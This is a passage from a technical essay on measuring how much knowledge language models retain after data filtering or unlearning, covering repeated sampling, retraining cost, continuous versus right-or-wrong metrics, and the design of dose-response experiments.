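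Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this approach to study model size. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them pass the test, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 samples. In models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, they could measure success rates of around 0.001%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. These rates rose steadily with model size.

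On a code-generation test, results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the largest model, which scored 5.990%. Other predictions were less accurate, such as 0.31% on a task of guessing films from emoji, where the measured rate was 0.26%. Even at higher resolution, performance on five of eight other tasks accelerated more than the scaling law allows.

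With so few successes per question, the estimates are also too high on average. If the true rate is 0.001 and r is 1, the average of 1/K is about 0.007. The relative error grows as the rate falls, so this bias would make the lower end of a dose-response curve look flatter than it is. Setting r to 2 and using 1/(K − 1) removes it. PassUntil also requires a test on which guessing scores zero, so it doesn't help with multiple choice.

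When only one wording counts as correct, p is the product of its token probabilities, so no sampling is needed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this method to test whether models could reproduce passages from their training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. They then solved the formula above for the number of samples a user would need to obtain the passage with a chosen probability.

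For Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 passages from company emails. With enough random samples from the model, the share rose to 9.04%. In one example with a larger Pythia model, greedy decoding followed the original for 36 tokens, then failed because the correct next token ranked second. The complete continuation still had a probability of 16.2%, so a user sampling from the model would need about six attempts on average to produce it.

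Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under repeated sampling. The greedy score can also be an overestimate. For a user who wants a 50% chance of obtaining each passage, Pythia 2.8B's rate under repeated sampling matches its greedy score only after more than 17 samples per passage.

With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage that it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. In 500,000 samples per email, only 0.3% of these emails reached a 90% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. A fifty-token passage is much harder to guess than a short answer in a knowledge test, so this result doesn't show that correct guesses are also rare on such tests.

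### Comparing with an unexposed model

Researchers have since applied repeated sampling to unlearning, a group of techniques meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that tests with greedy decoding could wrongly indicate that unlearning had worked. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the expected highest score among k sampled answers. In their test of facts about invented authors, each answer scores 1 if it implies the correct fact and 0 otherwise, so the measure is the average chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts.

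| Model with 1 billion parameters | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |

NPO and its variant BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods. Every model in the table scores much higher with more samples, including the one that never saw the facts, which reached 62% by guessing. BLUR-NPO's score of 55% is therefore no evidence that the model retained anything, whereas NPO scored 12 points above the unexposed model. A filtering experiment needs the same comparison, because a high score after many samples may only mean that the answers are easy to guess.

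The sampling settings also matter. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the few most probable tokens, scores on this test hardly rose with the number of samples. Such a setting can never produce a correct answer that contains an excluded token, no matter how many samples the experimenter draws.

Some models score near chance because they no longer answer questions properly. On WMDP-Bio, the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, another model unlearned with NPO scored 26% regardless of the number of samples. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and it wrote gibberish when asked for free-form answers. Its multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how much biology it had retained.

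Repeated sampling can miss knowledge too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The researchers had to supply the correct answer, so this shows only that the model can help to recognize it, a weaker ability than producing it. Recognition could still be enough for someone choosing between a few candidate answers.

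### How much training the model needs to catch up

An experimenter can also measure what remains by restoring the withheld training targets and counting how much more training the model needs to reach a fixed level of skill. Marosi and Antal did this with the models from their thinning experiments. They divided the number of training tokens each model needed after the targets were restored by the number a new model of the same size needed to reach the same level from scratch.

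To predict this cost, they used what they call logit distance:

logit distance = log odds of the chosen level − log odds of a reference model's skill.

The reference model is the same size as the filtered one but is trained from the start with the share of targets that the researchers later return to the filtered model's data. They measure its skill at the background loss the filtered model has reached when the targets return. Suppose the chosen level is 60%, or 0.41 in log odds, and the reference model has a skill of 80%, or 1.39. The logit distance is then 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. In chess and web text, each logit below zero reduced the number of tokens needed about tenfold. In chess, a filtered model at a distance of zero needed about 30% of the tokens required when training from the start, so the filtered model in this example would need roughly 3%.

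Among 207 runs that started from models scoring near their floor, logit distance correctly ordered 85% of pairs by how easily the models learned the subject. The score correctly ordered only 53%, which is close to chance. The score was itself a probability, so right-or-wrong marking does not explain this result. However, the researchers had selected runs in which the score hardly varied, so it had little chance to do well. The result is still relevant to a developer whose filtered models all score near the floor, because the remaining differences between their scores are a poor guide to how easily they would learn the subject.

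Logit distance doesn't directly measure leftover knowledge either. The calculation uses the filtered model's background loss, which ordered 77% of the pairs by itself, but not the model's answers. If a filtered model needs few tokens to learn the skill, that could therefore mean it has become good at learning chess in general. To test this, Marosi and Antal taught some models an artificial rule, made by swapping the labels of the correct replies to check according to a fixed scheme. New models learned the real and artificial rules about equally fast. The filtered models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the artificial rule as for the real one, so part of their advantage was specific to the skill that filtering was meant to keep them from learning.

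Models with the same score can also differ greatly in what they retain. Marosi and Antal compared models that had never trained on replies to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because replies to check were no longer among their training targets. Starting from the same probability of a legal reply, the models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the chosen level. Some of the unlearned models recovered most of the skill within 12 training steps on other chess positions, though none of the targets were replies to check. Models that had never learned the skill barely improved under the same training.

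A small residual dose also has a detectable effect. At the same background loss, chess models that had kept 3% of the check targets needed a quarter as much training as models that had kept none (ratio 0.25, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.31). Only two models had kept 3%, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A right-or-wrong score could easily fail to show this difference. In the earlier two-answer example with corpus support at 0.015, models at f = 0.03 and f = 0 both get the question wrong.

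### The case for a sharp metric

Right-or-wrong scores can be useful despite the weaknesses that seem to favour continuous ones. A developer who filters dangerous knowledge wants to know what a user could do with the model, and many tasks succeed only if every part is correct. Suppose a task needs 20 facts, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the model's chance of getting all 20 right falls from 12% to 1%. The model has lost a modest amount of knowledge but nearly all of its usefulness for this task, so a steep curve would accurately describe the risk.

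Hu and colleagues make a related argument against replacing exact match with smoother scores. They point out that evaluators care whether the model completes the task, and that a loss of 1.0 doesn't by itself indicate an accuracy of, say, 20%. They therefore sampled more answers instead of changing the metric.

However, the calculation assumes that the user gets one attempt and no other help. A user needs about 11 attempts with the weaker model to match the stronger model's 12% chance on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the weaker model has a 69% chance of producing at least one fully correct answer. The user still has to recognize that answer. A password is easy to check, but a laboratory procedure may take weeks to test, and a failure may not reveal which step was wrong.

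If the user can check each fact separately, most of the difference disappears. To collect all 20 facts, the user needs an average of 25 answers from the weaker model and 22 from the stronger one. Even without retries, the weaker model gets an average of 16 facts right and the stronger one gets 18. A user with some expertise might be able to correct the rest.

Retrying helps less if the model makes the same mistakes every time. A per-fact accuracy of 0.8 could mean that the model gets the same four of the 20 facts wrong on every attempt. The user would then have to find those four facts elsewhere and add them to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use harmful information supplied this way. If errors are independent, as originally assumed, supplying any ten of the 20 facts would raise the weaker model's chance of success from 1% to 11%, almost as high as the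 stronger model's chance without help.

Which kind of score is relevant therefore depends on how people would use the model. Exact match on the whole task is a reasonable measure for a novice who has one attempt and can't check the answer. Accuracy on single facts or the log-likelihood of each answer is a better guide for a patient user with reference books. Developers rarely know which kind of user they will face, and they can't limit the number of attempts on an openly released model.

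A sharp metric also measures success on one particular task. If the task needed only five facts, the same fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the chance of success from 59% to 33%. The model's usefulness really would change suddenly for the longer task and gradually for the shorter one, even though what the model has learned would not change suddenly.

### Why there is no single safe dose

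The dose at which a score reaches its floor depends on the test, which matters because developers might want to use that dose as a safe residual level. The next table shows the residual share at which the expected number of matches on the whole test falls to one, using the earlier power law for exact match with the invented values a = 0.051 and α = 0.6. Below that share, a score of zero becomes increasingly likely.

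| Test | Five-token answers | Ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 sample each | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 868 questions, 1 sample each | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 868 questions, 1,000 samples each | 0.13% | 0.4% |

The share of relevant text that appears safe to leave in varies by a factor of about 20, even though the models are the same. A developer who relied on the shortest test with the longest answers might accept a filter that leaves 2.6% of the relevant text. With that much left in, the probability of a correct five-token answer would still be about 10%.

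Multiple choice has the same problem, since the flip point depends on the wrong options. Corpus support can also keep the score above its floor at every dose. If exact match levels off at about 1%, as in the earlier five-token example, a test with 100 questions would still produce no matches about 36% of the time, while one with 868 would produce about nine on average. A developer using the smaller test might therefore report a safe dose when a developer using the larger one finds none.

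## How should a study test whether a threshold is real?

Right-or-wrong scores can create an apparent threshold or hide a real one, so a study of thresholds also needs a continuous score. The study needs many models that differ only in residual share. Few laboratories can afford to train more than a handful of large models, so the continuous score has to work on small ones.

### Continuous scores on small models

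Most of the evidence comes from a related problem, choosing between training corpora. Developers often train a small model on each corpus and assume that the corpus with the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* with 1,050 models, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Some corpora were versions of the same text with one kind of material removed, such as code or Reddit posts. For each pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether the corpus with the better small models also had the better models at the largest size, where they ranked models by cloze accuracy. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs.

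The researchers then scored the small models in other ways. Two scores use raw probabilities, either of the correct answer or of all the options together, and two others penalize probability on wrong options. On small models, the raw probabilities predicted the winner at least as well as any other score, and better on five of the ten tasks. With continuous scores, experiments that used 0.01% of the largest models' compute correctly predicted the winner in over 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests.

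At a tenth or more of the full compute, however, accuracy and the scores that penalize wrong options tended to predict better than the raw probabilities. On two mathematics benchmarks, no small-model score predicted the large models' accuracy well, but the rankings became over 80% predictable when the researchers also scored the large models by the probability of the correct answer. A continuous score can therefore be consistent across model sizes without predicting which questions a model gets right.

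In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why continuous scores help. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide both by the average score, then take the ratio of signal to noise, which has no unit. Their continuous score is bits per byte, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte). The table compares it with each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or exact match. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the errors are for predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from small models.

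| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Prediction error, usual score | Prediction error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

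Across all 30 benchmarks, bits per byte improved the ranking of corpora in 90% of cases and lowered the prediction error in 73%. Jeopardy and SQuAD are exceptions, and on both the usual score already had a high signal-to-noise ratio. Signal here means only that scores differ between models, so a filter that made a model unfamiliar with medical words would produce a strong signal even if the model had lost no medical facts.

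Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, connected the two kinds of score. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and fitted a power law that predicts task loss from model size and the amount of training text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss, L, into cloze accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

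Here b is close to chance, and k is negative because accuracy falls as the loss rises. The small models used 1% of the compute of two target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight benchmarks, the two steps predicted the target models' accuracy to within 2 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, the error was about 17% of the true score. Predicting accuracy directly, without task loss in between, gave average errors of over 30 points.

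The S-shaped curve, which was fitted to measured results, shows how a steady change in task loss can look like a threshold in accuracy. If each cut in the residual share adds the same amount to the task loss, accuracy will hardly change at first, then drop, then level off near chance. But Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained on one mixture of data. A filter may change the relation between loss and accuracy, because it also affects the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. The three studies share several authors and many models, and none of them varied the residual share of a subject.

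### Weaknesses of answer log-likelihood

Answer log-likelihood measures only one wording of the answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues observed in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability, which lowers the score of whichever one the test uses. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition cannot change which option ranks first if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. There is no such guarantee for log-likelihood. Suppose a model gives "iron oxide" a probability of 0.30 and "rust" 0.20, and filtering changes these to 0.05 and 0.45. The log-likelihood of "iron oxide" falls by 1.8 nats, although the model is as likely as before to give a correct answer.

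The remedy is to write several paraphrases of each answer. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) averages bits per byte over all the true answers to a question. In the example, the average of the two log-likelihoods would still fall by 0.5 nats, so it is better to add the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Adding the probabilities of "iron oxide" and "iron oxide dust" would count the second twice, because the probability of the first already includes it.

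Long answers have lower log-likelihoods, so a few of them can dominate an average. Dividing by the number of tokens helps if all the models share a tokenizer, as they do in *DETER*. If each model's tokenizer is built from its own filtered text, a medical term may be one token for one model and four for another, and only dividing by bytes is fair. Dividing by length doesn't change the shape of the curve for a single question, since the answer is the same at every dose, but it does change how much each question counts in the average. If filtering lowers the log-probability of one decisive word by 3 nats, the loss rises by 0.43 bits per byte on a 10-byte answer but only 0.07 on a 60-byte answer. A study should check that a break appears both with and without dividing by length.

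Log-likelihood reflects both knowledge of facts and familiarity with a field's vocabulary and style. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, may show how much text from the field a model was trained on. That total predicted the winning corpus about as well as the probability of the correct answer did, so part of likelihood's predictive power may have little to do with knowledge of facts.

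The experimenter can separate the two by pairing each true answer with a false one of similar length and style and recording the difference between their log-likelihoods. Suppose filtering lowers the log-likelihood of "Saturn" from −1 to −4 in a question about Titan. If "Neptune" falls from −4 to −7, the difference is still 3 nats, so filtering has probably made the model less likely to produce planet names without removing the fact. If "Neptune" stays at −4, the difference falls to zero. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) also checks matched pairs of texts by calculating how much of the difference comes from the few words that matter.

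The two answers should be about equally common in the unfiltered corpus; otherwise, the filter may weaken one more than the other. Using the difference also reduces sensitivity, because scores that penalize wrong answers were among the less informative ones on Magnusson and colleagues' small models. A study should therefore report the log-likelihood as well as the difference.

Filtering can also damage a model's general ability, for example by removing textbooks that cover several subjects. A study can check for this by testing the model on a related field whose text the filter keeps. Rathi and Radford use biology as a control for medicine. If scores in both fields break at the same dose, the cause is probably not the loss of medical text alone. Subtracting the change in biology from the change in medicine gives a more specific measure, but it may overcorrect, since models also learn some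 biology from medical text. Testing an unrelated field such as law can show how much of the damage is general.

Finally, some methods, such as token masking, act directly on the loss that the experimenter measures. *DETER*'s own method goes further and periodically trains the model to predict medical documents worse. *DETER* compared a version in which this training shared its running averages of past updates with ordinary training and a version in which it kept separate ones. In models with 113 million parameters, sharing the averages made the loss on medical articles 11.0 nats higher than in an unfiltered model, while keeping them separate made it 0.5 nats higher. Yet an attacker needed almost the same amount of retraining to undo either version (1.62 and 1.66 times as much as after filtering alone). Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

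A study of thresholds can avoid the problem by removing whole documents at random from the domain being filtered out. If it must test token masking, matched false answers help when the filter masks both the correct answer and the false one. Generated answers provide another check. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) notes that generative models with good likelihoods can still produce poor samples.

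### The models to train

Suitable residual shares would be 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003, 0.001 and 0. The nonzero shares are about equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a jump at a low dose is as easy to see as one at a high dose. The unexposed model, at f = 0, shows where the curve should level off. Labelling can miss relevant documents, so the experimenter could also add invented facts to the removed domain before filtering. At a residual share of zero, the model would have seen none of those facts.

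All the models should train on the same number of tokens, so the experimenter should replace the removed text with text from other domains. Otherwise the strictly filtered models would train for less time and might do worse at everything. The medical documents that stay should be a random sample. If the experimenter varies a classifier's threshold instead, the documents left at low doses are those that look least medical, so the kind of text changes along with the amount.

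A study should use several seeds at each dose, with a separate sample of documents for each seed. If a subject makes up 0.2% of a run of 10 billion tokens, a residual share of 0.001 leaves 20,000 tokens, or perhaps 20 documents. The result could depend heavily on which 20 are kept. Eight doses with three seeds each require 24 training runs.

Every model should answer the same questions, scored by exact match, multiple choice, cloze scoring and log-likelihood. Small models may first need practice on other subjects in answering multiple-choice questions by letter, or the study can rely on cloze scoring instead. Experimenters who save the log-probability of every option on every question can recalculate most of the scores later and plot them by fact and by seed.

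### How many questions and seeds

Suppose two filtered models score close to 25% on 1,000 four-option questions each. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) = 1.9 percentage points.

The observed difference has to exceed 3.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The next table gives the chance that the study detects a true difference of a given size.

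| True difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 18% |
| 3.8 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 5.4 points | 80% |

A study of this size will therefore miss most differences below about 4 points and will miss a difference of 5 points about a quarter of the time. To detect 2 points with 80% probability, it would need about 7,400 questions per model. If the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the difference it detects 80% of the time falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points.

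Adding test questions does not remove the variation between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at 1 billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of two single runs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.9 points. Averaging three runs on each side lowers the detectable difference to about 4.6 points.

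A study that measures log-likelihood needs far fewer questions near the floor. If the change between two models has a standard deviation of 2 nats across questions, 1,000 questions are enough to detect an average drop of 0.18 nats, or about 16% in the typical probability of the answer. The random seed still matters. In Marosi and Antal's study, the measured effect of the same filter differed by 0.31 logits between two 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds.

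Averaging checkpoints from the end of a run reduces noise with little extra compute. Heineman and colleagues found that it raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. They also found that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints tend to vary more between seeds. But researchers cannot tell from one run's checkpoints whether another seed would have failed to learn the subject at all.

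### Comparing a smooth curve with a break

To test whether a curve has a break, the experimenter can fit two curves to the same scores. The first is smooth and can be Marosi and Antal's formula, with its starting level, sensitivity and corpus support as fitted parameters. The second adds a drop of size J to the first when f is below some share f\*. Because J can be zero, the second curve always fits at least as well as the first, even if the extra drop only follows noise. A fairer comparison leaves out one dose at a time, fits both curves to the rest and checks which one predicts the omitted score better. The experimenter should compare the prediction errors with the spread between seeds, because a break smaller than that spread could be noise. If the scores are accuracies, both curves need a lower limit at chance level.

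Leaving out doses works less well next to the break. If the score is high at 0.03 and low at 0.01, the break could lie anywhere between them, and the curve cannot predict on which side an omitted dose would fall. The experimenter should therefore train new models at doses inside the gap. Suppose the log-likelihood is −2 at 0.03 and −5 at 0.01. At 0.017, about halfway on a logarithmic scale, a gradual decline would give a score of roughly −3.5, while a break would give one close to either −2 or −5. Halving the gap three times on this scale narrows it from a factor of 3 to about 1.15.

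A threshold caused by limited capacity need not be perfectly sharp, so the fitted break should have an adjustable width. The experimenter should also decide in advance how narrow and how large a drop must be to count as a break, because a steep enough smooth curve can look like one.

### Four possible outcomes

For each possible outcome, the table gives invented values for accuracy on four-option cloze questions and for the average log-likelihood of the correct answer, in nats.

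| Where the break appears | Score | f = 0.1 | f = 0.03 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Accuracy | 61% | 59% | 28% | 27% |
| | Log-likelihood | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Accuracy only | Accuracy | 61% | 59% | 28% | 27% |
| | Log-likelihood | −1.8 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| Log-likelihood only | Accuracy | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| | Log-likelihood | −4.2 | −4.4 | −7.5 | −7.6 |
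| Neither | Accuracy | 61% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| | Log-likelihood | −1.8 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −4.2 |

A break in both scores at the same dose is evidence of a real threshold. The evidence is strong if the break recurs with new seeds and new samples of documents, the related field shows no break, and the difference between true and false answers also shows one. A single sample of documents is weak evidence, because the cut from 0.03 to 0.01 might happen to remove the one textbook that explained most of the subject. Even a well-supported threshold applies only to the model size in the experiment.

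If accuracy drops sharply at one cut while the log-likelihood of the correct answer falls steadily, the threshold is probably an artifact of the metric. In the example, each cut lowers the log-likelihood by 0.8 nats, but one of them lowers accuracy by 31 points. To test this explanation, the experimenter can fit an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss, using checkpoints of the unfiltered model. If the filtered models fall on the same curve, the gradual rise in loss is enough to explain the drop. If their accuracy is well below the curve, the filter has probably also changed the likelihoods of the wrong answers. The difference in log-likelihood between the correct and wrong answers may then show a sudden change that the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone does not show.

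A break in log-likelihood alone has two main explanations. The model may have lost knowledge at a level where accuracy was already near chance. In the example, the correct answers become about 22 times less likely at one cut, while accuracy falls by one point, a drop too small to detect with 1,000 questions. Alternatively, the model may have lost only the field's vocabulary. Lost knowledge is more likely if the difference in log-likelihood between true and false answers breaks at the same dose, and lost vocabulary is more likely if it stays smooth. Repeated sampling can also find correct answers that are too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Brief retraining can show whether the break disappears within a few steps, as the extra loss did in *DETER*.

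If neither score shows a break, the result supports a gradual decline over the tested doses, at least on average. Averaging can hide abrupt losses that happen at different doses for different facts, so the plots by fact and by seed are especially important here. Doses below the smallest nonzero share remain untested, but comparison with the unexposed model gives a rough limit on the size of any drop there. If the average log-likelihood at f = 0.001 is only 0.2 nats above its value at f = 0, any collapse in the average between those doses is probably no larger than 0.2 nats. If the gap is 3 nats, a large collapse could still lie between them, and finding it would require testing lower doses.
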